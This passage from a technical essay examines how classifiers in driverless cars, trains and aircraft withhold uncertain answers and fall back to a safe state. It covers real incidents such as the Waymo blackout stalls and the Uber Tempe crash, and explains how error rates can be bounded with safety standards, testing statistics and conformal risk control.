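Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the Commission's definition of a stop the car could not end without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing stops with cars, but it also reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo notes that its count includes cars waiting in ordinary congestion, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the stops were due to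 omissions.

The harm is also hard to measure. SFMTA found 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the Saturday before. In seven of them, a stopped Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, once for 41 minutes. SFMTA says it often cannot distinguish the effects of the cars from those of the outage, and it believes busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

### One cause, hundreds of requests

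Laboratory tests of rejectors treat each input separately. In San Francisco, hundreds of cars encountered the same unusual sight on the same afternoon, and their requests all went to the same people.

Suppose 400 cars each reach a dark signal every ten minutes and request help from four assistants, who take half a minute per request and so can answer eight a minute in total. A queue forms, but it eventually stops growing because waiting cars send no new requests.

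| Share of dark signals at which a car asks | Cars standing still | Wait for a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 2 | Half a minute |
| 25% | 80 | 10 minutes |
| 50% | 240 | 30 minutes |

In the second row, each moving car sends a request every 40 minutes on average. The assistants send eight replies a minute, which is just enough to keep 320 cars moving. The other 80 stand still, and each waits ten minutes for a reply. Moving cars ask two and a half times as often as in the first row, and the wait is 20 times as long.

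Chow's rule is harder to apply here because the harm from one car withholding an answer depends on how many others are doing the same at that moment. A designer who estimates that harm from ordinary days, when replies arrive promptly, will set a cut-off that is much too strict for a blackout.

Waymo's backlog may have had causes besides a shortage of people. If all 7,000 crossings fell between the start of the outage and the suspension, there were about 25 a minute. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) puts the number of remote assistants at about 70, in the United States and the Philippines. Seventy people taking half a minute per request could answer 140 requests a minute. The figure of 70 comes from a weak source, and the assistants also serve other cities, but the backlog suggests that requests came in bursts, took much longer than half a minute, or were delayed in transmission. A blackout that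 triggers the fallback to remote assistants can also disrupt the mobile network the fallback depends on. A Waymo spokesperson, quoted by LightSource, said that the outage's effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations.

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith suspects in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the software for sorting and assigning requests may also have been inadequate. He noticed pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If three are stopped in a row, answering the last one first doesn't help because the cars ahead still block it, so the order of responses has to depend on where the cars are.

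The city's dispatchers then made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, totalling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it apparently on hold. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports testimony from the head of the city's emergency department that police and firefighters are becoming a "default roadside assistance". They are an unplanned part of the fallback, and they are busiest when the cars need them most. Emergency calls that day were about 40% above average.

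A human assistant can also give a wrong answer. Blasting News describes a case, reported by US accident investigators, in which a Waymo correctly withheld an answer about a school bus with flashing lights, and an assistant mistakenly told it to pass.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, called the blackout an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). That distinction helps in assigning blame but is less useful for design, because the cars' software sends the requests and the acceptable rate depends on how many the company can answer. SFMTA has asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them. Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of assistants to cars at a city hearing in March 2026, so outsiders can't check whether it has enough assistants.

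### "More decisively"

Waymo responded mainly by having its cars request confirmation less often. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which lets its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also triggers an alert. The company says it introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment.

This could mean that Waymo relaxed the cut-off and accepted more errors, or that the cars have better evidence and can withhold fewer answers without making more errors. Suppose a classifier reports "dark" for 99% of dark signals and for 0.1% of working ones. On an ordinary day, when perhaps one signal in 1,000 is dark, about half of its "dark" reports are wrong, so a car has good reason to ask. In an area where nine signals in ten are dark, only about one such report in 9,000 is wrong, so asking mostly wastes time.

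That benefit lasts only as long as the information is correct. If power returns but the region stays marked, half the "dark" reports are wrong again and the cars no longer request confirmation. The mark therefore needs an expiry time, like the stored "track clear" on the train.

Detecting a dark signal also isn't enough to decide whether to go. Police directed traffic at some intersections during the blackout, and a car that treats such an intersection as a four-way stop may drive against an officer's signal. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 to update their software because of problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. No public evidence shows that the changes after the blackout contributed to the recall. Waymo hasn't published how often its more decisive cars are wrong, so we can't tell how much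 safety, if any, it gave up.

### Frozen fleets, floods and roadworks

On 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. The outage affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Caixin Global (2026) attributes the safety stops to a suspected system failure and mentions minor collisions. Police reported no injuries, but online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending the stationary taxis, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

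The cars in Wuhan apparently stopped because of a shared fault, and nothing suggests that their classifications were uncertain. Better calibration or more remote assistants would therefore probably not have helped. But the stop affected the traffic behind them in the same way as one caused by an uncertain classification.

Waymo's cars have erred in floods both by driving into the water and by stopping in front of it. In May 2026, the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some drove into flooded roads in Texas, and it tightened the weather limits on its fleet. In a storm on 18 November, its cars in San Francisco stopped at the water instead. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* describes one standing in a flooded crosswalk while other drivers steered around it. The mayor counted at least five stuck cars, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica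 inundó San Francisco* (2026), and remote staff needed half an hour to get one of them into the right-hand lane. Stopping is less dangerous for the passengers than driving into a flood, but it moves some of the risk to everyone else on the street.

Waymo withdrew its Bay Area cars before the next storm, partly to keep roads clear for emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Keeping the cars in the depot avoids nearly all the problems of stopping in traffic, but it requires a forecast, which isn't available for events such as a substation fire.

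The most serious action by a regulator in 2026 concerned cars that failed to stop. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, which it called an "imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Three had entered a closed section of one freeway, and another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Earlier fixes had not solved the problem. According to a recall notice quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a car might fail to recognise the zone or give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. If it fails to recognise the zone, a remote assistant can't correct the mistake because the car doesn't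 request help.

### When pulling over does the damage

A crash in the same city two years before the blackout shows that leaving the traffic lane, as many critics wanted the cars to do, isn't always the safer choice. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the side of the road, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

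According to Cruise's recall notice to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car moved a second time because its software had classified the collision as a side impact. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after such an impact. If it had recognised a frontal impact with a person, it would have kept the car where it was. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary in such a case.

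The first stop was a reasonable response to a real person in the road. The later harm occurred because the software misclassified the impact and selected the wrong fallback, without flagging the classification as doubtful. A car needs perception to reach a minimal risk condition at the roadside, and a collision may damage or block its sensors. If the software had treated the type of impact as unknown, the safest default would have been to stay put and call for help. During the blackout, the same default left cars in front of an ambulance and fire crews.

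### Braking for something that isn't there

During San Francisco's blackout, all the stops that arose from requests for help were omissions. A car can also brake because it detects an obstacle that doesn't exist or mistakes a harmless object for a dangerous one. Such a misclassification tends to endanger the driver behind more than an omission does, because the controller responds as if a collision were seconds away.

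Suppose two cars travel one behind the other at 25 metres a second (90 km/h). The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the front car also brakes at 8, the driver behind needs a gap of 37.5 metres to avoid hitting it. If the front car slows at only 2, about 3 metres is enough. A car that lacks an answer can often slow down gently while it still has some allowance left, but one that falsely detects a pedestrian brakes with full force.

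The largest US government investigation of such braking concerns Honda. In 2022, NHTSA began investigating Accord and CR-V models whose emergency brakes engaged unexpectedly (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2022). According to Automotive Fleet, drivers reported braking when nothing was in the way, sometimes with large changes of speed, and the agency noted the greater risk of a rear-end collision. A week before opening the Honda investigation, NHTSA had begun a similar one into 416,000 Teslas. By April 2024, the Honda investigation covered about 3 million vehicles (Carrier Management, 2024). A separate investigation of the Honda Insight and Passport reached the same advanced stage as the first in 2025 (NHTSA, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*).

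| Honda models | Vehicles | Reports | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accord and CR-V, February 2022 | 1,732,000 | 278 | 6 |
| Accord and CR-V, April 2024 | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 |
| Insight and Passport, 2025 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 |

In April 2024, there was about one report for every 1,000 vehicles, and about one report in 60 involved a crash. Neither ratio measures how often the brakes engage unnecessarily. Most drivers who notice a brief jolt probably don't report it, while those who crash have good reason to. The figures also include unconfirmed allegations. According to NHTSA, dealers told some owners that they couldn't reproduce the problem, or that the system was working normally.

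Designers have treated unnecessary braking as a hazard of its own. In SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system from 2022, Borg and colleagues called it "braking for ghosts" when the camera's network mistook another object on a collision course, such as an animal or a traffic cone, for a pedestrian. Because the system always brakes at full power, they allowed false detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres, but let the network miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

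A false-detection limit of 0.1% per image is less strict than it looks. SMIRK's camera takes 40 images in the last four seconds before a collision. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false detection in those images is about 4%, which is equivalent to a false detection for one traffic cone in 25. SMIRK's familiarity check, which can veto braking, is meant to lower that chance.

The US rule on emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, also tests for false activation. The Department of Transportation's 2023 proposal included two such tests, and the final rule kept both. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover trenches in the road, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. The car drives at 80 km/h, and its emergency braking may not add more than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, about 2.5 metres per second squared.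 That is close to the gentle stop in the example above, so the rule permits a false detection as long as the response is mild. Two staged scenes are weak evidence of how a car will behave among bridges, shadows and road signs. The rule's deadline is 1 September 2029, but in April 2026 carmakers were unsure whether it would take effect and in what form, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

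### The second that Uber's test car waited

Unnecessary braking is dangerous, so engineers try to suppress it, but suppressing it also creates risk. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, reconstructed the car's data in its 2019 report.

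The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 70 km/h and was more than 100 metres away. The software then changed its classification repeatedly, between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It was not designed to recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Each time the class changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting where she would go. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object, sometimes a stationary one, although she was walking steadily into the car's path.

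The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would cause hard braking, so they had built in a one-second delay, during which the software held back the brakes while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. The operator had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety practices.

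The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the one-second delay began. A rough calculation shows that if the brakes had taken effect at once, slowing the car at 7 metres per second squared, the collision would still have happened, but at less than 30 km/h, a speed at which most pedestrians survive.

The design had two flaws in how it handled omissions. The changing labels were a strong sign that the classifier couldn't identify the object, but the software never treated them as a "no answer" that could have slowed the car several seconds earlier. Detecting that something large was moving into the lane would have been enough reason to slow down. Later, the software withheld braking for a second without alerting anyone, and the human fallback could have used that second only if she had known it had begun.

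Uber's engineers had also switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking while their own system was driving, to stop the two interfering with each other. In simulations by Volvo, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Uber removed the delay after the crash.

### Why people switch protection off

Real emergencies are rare, so even a good system can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a driver's car brakes for nothing once in 20,000 kilometres and for a real danger once in 200,000. Ten of every 11 interventions are then false, and the driver might naturally conclude that the system is broken.

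A system that makes ten false stops for every justified one may still be worth keeping. If one false stop in 60 led to a crash, as in the Honda reports, ten would cause 0.17 crashes on average. If the justified stop prevents a crash half the time, it prevents 0.5 on average. The case for keeping the system is likely stronger than these figures suggest, because most harmless false stops probably go unreported, which would make one in 60 too high. Drivers may not see this benefit, though, because they feel every false stop and may not realise that a justified one prevented a crash.

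Professionals also disable safety systems that raise too many false alarms. At Guam's airport, a ground system was supposed to warn air traffic controllers when an aircraft flew too low, but the Federal Aviation Administration had disabled it in almost the whole area around the airport because of nuisance warnings. In August 1997, a Korean Air jumbo jet descended into a hill short of the runway, and 228 people died. The National Transportation Safety Board listed the disabled warning among the contributing factors. Although the system could only warn controllers, the pressure to silence it was the same as Uber's engineers felt.

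Standard 127 is meant to reduce the temptation to switch emergency braking off. Except in police vehicles, it forbids any control whose only purpose is to do so. It allows controls that also serve another purpose, such as a towing mode in which emergency braking could not work safely. The ban makes the false-activation tests more important, because a driver whose car brakes for shadows can't simply switch the system off.

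Withheld answers create a different kind of pressure, which is to loosen the rules that cause stops. After a doubtful "obstacle" message, engineers want to raise the threshold for braking, which makes the car miss more real obstacles. When a robotaxi stops to wait for confirmation, its operator is tempted to remove that step, which lets the car act on more wrong decisions. In both cases the complaints come from people who experienced a needless stop, because the people whom a stop would protect don't yet know that they will need it. An operator can resist this pressure by recording the two kinds of stop separately and, before loosening either rule, checking how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong.

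## Can the remaining errors be shown to be rare enough?

Before a system goes into service, safety standards require an estimate of how many errors the classifier's rule for withholding answers lets through. An operator can't get that estimate by checking the withheld answers, because those checks show only how many more errors a looser rule would let through.

### Limits per demand and per hour

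IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, has four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs, each with a limit on failures. For a function needed at most once a year, such as shutting off the gas after a pipe bursts, the limit is on the probability that it fails on demand. For a function needed more often or continuously, the limit is on dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
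|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| SIL 2 | 10<sup>−3</sup> to 10<sup>−2</sup> | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| SIL 3 | 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| SIL 4 | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> |

These limits apply to a whole function, such as stopping for obstacles, so engineers have to work out the classifier's share. At the train camera's 36,000 decisions an hour, SIL 3 would allow one error in 360 billion decisions if every wrong answer were dangerous. Counting obstacles makes more sense, because misclassifying one image does no harm if the next ones are classified correctly in time. Under SIL 3, a train that meets two obstacles a day could miss no more than about one in 830,000.

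### Detected and undetected failures

IEC 61508 also separates dangerous failures that the system detects from those it doesn't. Suppose the gas valve fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average. If only a yearly test can reveal the failure, the valve has been broken for half a year on average by the time anyone finds out, so it is out of action about 4.4% of the time. If a monitor reveals the failure at once and the repair takes eight hours, that share falls to 0.008%. In general, for undetected failures at a rate λ<sub>DU</sub>, detected ones at λ<sub>DD</sub>, a test interval T and a repair time R, the probability of failure on demand is about

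λ<sub>DU</sub> × T/2 + λ<sub>DD</sub> × R

This is the formal reason for preferring omissions. The rejector moves a wrong answer from the undetected group to the detected one. If we treat every wrong answer as dangerous, the terms apply to the invented classifier from earlier sections as follows.

| Classifier's output | Functional safety term | Per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, withheld (φ<sub>m</sub>) | Dangerous failure, detected | 100 |
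| Wrong answer, delivered (ε<sub>w</sub>) | Dangerous failure, undetected | 20 |
| Right answer, withheld (φ<sub>c</sub>) | Safe failure | 80 |

Safety engineers call the rejector's recall *diagnostic coverage*. Here it is 100 out of 120, or 83%, which is low under IEC 61508, where low coverage starts at 60%, medium at 90% and high at 99%.

For a function in continuous use without a second channel, the standard lets engineers leave detected failures out of the count only if the system can find the failure and reach a safe state before harm occurs. A train can meet that condition when its camera withholds an answer, but an aircraft can't if its only camera does so just before touchdown.

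A second measure in the standard, the *safe failure fraction*, suits rejectors badly because a designer can raise it by making the train stop unnecessarily. It is the share of all failures that are either safe or detected, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. If the rejector withheld another 200 correct answers and caught no more errors, the fraction would rise to 95%.

The standard intends these measures for hardware that wears out or breaks at random. A trained network's errors are systematic, because it gives the same wrong answer every time it receives the same image. For systematic software faults, IEC 61508 requires careful development instead of a failure rate. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that a failure probability still makes sense for a network because its inputs arrive at random. That seems right, but the probability then applies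 to the network in particular surroundings, and it changes when they do.

### One per cent of what?

*On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) was an early attempt to hold classifiers to such a limit. Its example is a classifier that detects attacks on a car's internal network. Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli assigned the classifier the lowest integrity level for road vehicles, treated it as a rarely needed function, and derived a tolerable risk of 0.01.

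They then ran 12 classifiers on nine sets of network data. For each of the 108 combinations, they looked for the range of scores where missed attacks were concentrated, and withheld "no attack" answers in that range until the remaining missed attacks were at most 1% of all answers. In 43 combinations, more than 90% of the answers remained usable.

However, a limit per demand should apply to attacks, because each attack is a demand on the detector. One of the 43 successes is the method LOF, on a data set where about 6.5% of the inputs were attacks. Missed attacks made up 6.58% of its answers, so it must have missed nearly all the attacks. Withholding fewer than 10% of the answers brought missed attacks below 1% of all answers, but that could still be 15% of the attacks, too many even for SIL 1. Another combination qualified because the classifier labelled every input an attack and so never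 missed one. The 43 successes therefore don't show that 43 classifiers could meet an integrity level.

### How many tests without an error?

Testing can establish an upper limit on the error rate if there are enough independent cases. If a classifier errs with probability p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So if a classifier makes no errors in n tests, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n.

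| Limit to be shown | Independent tests, all passed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 830,000 | About 2.5 million |

A single error raises the number of tests needed to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000 from about 30,000 to about 47,000. A classifier must also be much better than the limit to have a fair chance of passing. If its true error rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the limit, it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 tests without an error. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

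For the train, only images that contain an obstacle test for the dangerous error. A train that meets two obstacles a day would take 41 years to meet 30,000. A fleet of 500 such trains would take a month, but only if the software stayed the same, because testing has to start again when the network is retrained.

Video makes it tempting to cheat. At ten images a second, 30,000 images take 50 minutes to record, but consecutive images of one cow are nearly the same test repeated. A standard correction for clustered data shows how much this matters. If each obstacle appears in m images and the errors on those images have a correlation of ρ, the m images are worth about

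m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 300 images of each cow and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. So 30,000 images of 100 cows are worth roughly 200 tests. If the classifier passes them all, the error rate is below about 1.5%, which is 150 times the limit that the number of images seems to support.

### What a statistical guarantee says

Some methods choose the rejector's cut-off from labelled data and attach a guarantee to the result. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start from a trained network and any confidence score. They try k cut-offs, where k is about the base-2 logarithm of the number of labelled images, halving the search range each time. If a cut-off delivers n answers and e of them are wrong, the method calculates the error rate b at which so few errors would be very unlikely. It solves

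Σ<sub>j=0…e</sub> C(n, j) b<sup>j</sup> (1 − b)<sup>n−j</sup> = δ/k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is false. With no errors, the left side is just (1 − b)<sup>n</sup>, as in the testing calculation. Dividing δ by k is the price of choosing the cut-off and testing it on the same data. For 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, it raises the number of error-free answers from 30,000 to about 58,000.

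Geifman and El-Yaniv prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled images, the error rate among delivered answers is at most b. The proof assumes that all images, labelled and future, are drawn independently from the same distribution. The bound holds even if the confidence score is poor, although the rejector may then have to withhold most answers.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using about 5,000 labelled images and a target error rate of 1%. On another 5,000 images, the network delivered 79% of its answers, and 0.92% of those were wrong. They report a guaranteed limit of 0.99% with 99.9% confidence, but their formula gives a limit of about 1.5%. Their figures imply about 31 errors among some 3,900 delivered answers on the labelled images. If the true error rate were 0.99%, so few errors would occur about one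 time in eight, whereas 99.9% confidence requires no more than one in 1,000. The published limit therefore looks too low, though the theorem is unaffected.

A newer family of methods starts from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). It applies to any penalty that can only fall as a setting gets stricter. For a rejector, let the penalty be 1 if an answer is both wrong and delivered, and 0 otherwise. The method takes the loosest cut-off for which

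(e + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is now the number of all labelled images, including those on which the rejector withholds. The expected penalty on the next image is then at most α. For 1 in 10,000, this takes only 9,999 images without a delivered error, a third of what the testing calculation requires. The saving comes from a weaker promise. The limit holds on average over all the sets of labelled images that the engineers might have collected, so the set they actually have may lead to a worse error rate.

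The guarantee also covers ε<sub>w</sub>, the share of all decisions that are delivered and wrong, not the share of delivered answers that are wrong. A rejector that almost never answers has a tiny ε<sub>w</sub> even if every answer it delivers is wrong. The error rate among delivered answers can also rise as the cut-off gets stricter. If a classifier gets one of ten images wrong and is most confident about that one, delivering all ten answers gives an error rate of 10%, and delivering only the two most confident gives 50%.

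Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, deals with that case. He chooses the loosest cut-off that keeps the error rate among delivered answers at or below α on the labelled images, and proves that

Pr(right, given delivered) ≥ 1 − α − 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

K measures how unstable the cut-off is. It is the largest number of places the cut-off moves in the ranking of answers when one image is left out, and E[K] is the average of K. If the score ranks answers reasonably well, K should be small. The last term hardly matters for everyday error rates, but it does for a limit of 1 in 10,000. With 20,000 images, the term doubles the permitted error rate even if E[K] is only 1, and reducing the term to a tenth of the limit takes 200,000 images. Engineers also have to estimate E[K] from their data, so the guarantee depends partly on an estimate.

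### Why shifted data voids the guarantee

Both conformal results require the images to be *exchangeable*, meaning that the labelled images and the next one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The first snow of winter breaks this condition. Suppose engineers set a cut-off using summer images, and it limits errors to 1 in 10,000. In service, 1% of the delivered answers concern snowy images, and 5% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is then about 6 in 10,000, even though the proof is correct, because its guarantee does not cover the snowy images.

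Later versions relax the condition. *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (2024) keeps the guarantee for a family of shifts, such as changes in the proportions of certain groups of images. The designer has to specify the family in advance, and it can cover more snow than usual only if the labelled images include snow. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) lets the designer give more weight to labelled examples that should resemble the new data, such as recent ones. The limit it guarantees loosens as the remaining difference between the labelled and new data grows, and nobody can measure that difference for weather the camera has not yet encountered.

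The guarantees also describe an average over images, but missing a single cow can cause a collision. A rejector can meet its limit over a year of mostly empty track and still let through a wrong answer on every image of a cow lying down.

### The Bremen hazard rate

Gleirscher and colleagues combined assumed error rates into an hourly rate for their freight train detector, which has three modules of two channels each. Their limit is 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour, the upper end of SIL 3. They justify this limit by noting that a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

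They assume that each channel misses an obstacle with a probability of 4%, and that the train meets an obstacle or badly degraded images twice in 24 hours. If the misses are independent, both channels of a module miss with a probability of 0.04², or 0.0016. The hazard rate for the three modules together is therefore

2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10<sup>−10</sup> per hour

which is almost 300 times better than the limit. They also give a rate of 6 × 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour for a single module, but their own inputs lead to 1.3 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. Either figure is far above the limit, so the slip doesn't affect the argument for using three.

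In this calculation, disagreements between modules count as detected failures, so only unanimous misses remain undetected. Multiplying six probabilities makes those misses look extremely rare. Even if each channel missed one obstacle in ten, the same formula would give 8 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour and the detector would pass. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that the channels miss obstacles independently. If just one obstacle in 1,000 is so hard to see that all six channels miss it, the hazard rate is 8 × 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour, more than 800 times the limit, however well the channels detect everything else.

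Testing could in principle show that the errors are rare enough without assuming independence. The detector as a whole is allowed to miss at most one obstacle in 830,000, so it would have to detect 2.5 million independent obstacles in a row. To avoid such a large test, Gleirscher and colleagues propose sorting the images that each channel recognises as obstacles into classes. They would then draw test pictures until every class has appeared, as a collector buys packets until the set of coupons is complete. They would keep drawing for long enough that an additional class, made up of overlooked obstacles, should also have appeared. If it doesn't appear, they conclude that no such class exists.

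The earlier arithmetic also applies to this test. If a class makes up a share p of all obstacles, the probability that it doesn't appear in n draws is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so excluding such a class with 95% confidence takes about 3/p pictures. The test is practical for a channel that may miss a few obstacles in 100. Getting from that miss rate to 10<sup>−10</sup> still depends on the six channels failing independently.

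### Twelve images of a runway sign

Pai works in the opposite direction, from a limit for the aircraft down to a requirement for the network. His example, adapted from an earlier study, is a system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. The pilot is supposed to see the sign anyway, so the safety assessment rates a missing warning as minor and allows it once in 1,000 flight hours. The share of this allowance for missed signs is 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

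As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network examines 12 images, and the system issues a warning if it finds the sign in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each image is missed with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

Σ<sub>i=7…12</sub> C(12, i) p<sup>i</sup> (1 − p)<sup>12−i</sup>

The formula gives the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 when the network misses about 12.4% of images (p). Pai sets the requirement for p at 10%, which gives about 5 missed signs in 100,000, so a network that misses one image in ten would be good enough for the system.

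Pai accepts that images from one approach aren't independent. He argues that engineers can still assume independence when setting the requirement, because purely random errors lie between the best case and the worst, but that they must then verify the system on realistic sequences. The first part of this argument is weak. A network that finds 90% of signs in every image of them, and the other 10% in none, also misses the sign in 10% of images. It meets the per-image requirement but fails on one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

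Pai derives a minimum test set of 26,393 independent images, enough to put the measured miss rate within 1.2 percentage points of the true one with 99.9% confidence. This is a sound check of the rate per image, but it doesn't show whether the misses cluster on the same signs. To verify the limit itself, engineers would need about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a failure. That number is smaller, but each approach requires 12 images and either a taxiing aircraft or a convincing simulation.

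When the network misses a sign, the pilot gets no warning, so the failure goes undetected. Pai's design has no rejector that could report a dirty lens or an unreadable sign. The design is acceptable because the pilot is the main protection. If the system had to brake by itself, a missed sign would be a more severe failure, and every number in the calculation would have to be stricter.

### What the rules require

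The rules for machine learning in safety functions are still being developed and differ by industry. IEC 61508 predates modern neural networks and mentions artificial intelligence mainly as a way to correct faults, a use it advises against from SIL 2 upwards. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI published in January 2024, only describes options. ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to turn those options into requirements, was still in preparation in 2025.

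For road vehicles, ISO published the specification ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance in March 2024 and began consulting on its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. According to Pai, the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE had not finished their joint standard by mid-2025. Gleirscher and colleagues found in 2023 that European railway standards did not cover learned functions or unstaffed trains on open lines.

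| Rules | Monitoring | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, basis for TS 22440 | A detector that switches to a backup, a supervisor that enforces limits, or diverse redundancy | Depends on the function |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Monitoring while driving, as one of several measures in the design, and after release | Left to the vehicle's overall safety concept |
| EASA guidance | Checks that inputs stay within the declared conditions and outputs within performance limits | Left to the aircraft's safety assessment |
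| European railway standards | Detection of hardware faults | A detected fault must lead to the safe state |

The options in TR 5469 closely match the rival classifier designs: a rejector with a fallback, a Simplex-style outside monitor, and several channels with a vote. TR 5469 doesn't choose between them. The railway rule fits omissions best, but it comes from standards that don't yet accept a neural network as the component that fails.

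None of these documents gives an acceptable rate of remaining misclassifications for a classifier. Pai points out that the aviation guidance gives no method for deriving one from the limit for the whole system. ANSI/UL 4600, which Gleirscher and colleagues would use for their train, sets no numerical limits for integrity levels either. A manufacturer therefore has to propose its own rate and defend it to an assessor, along with the assumption that its test cases were independent.
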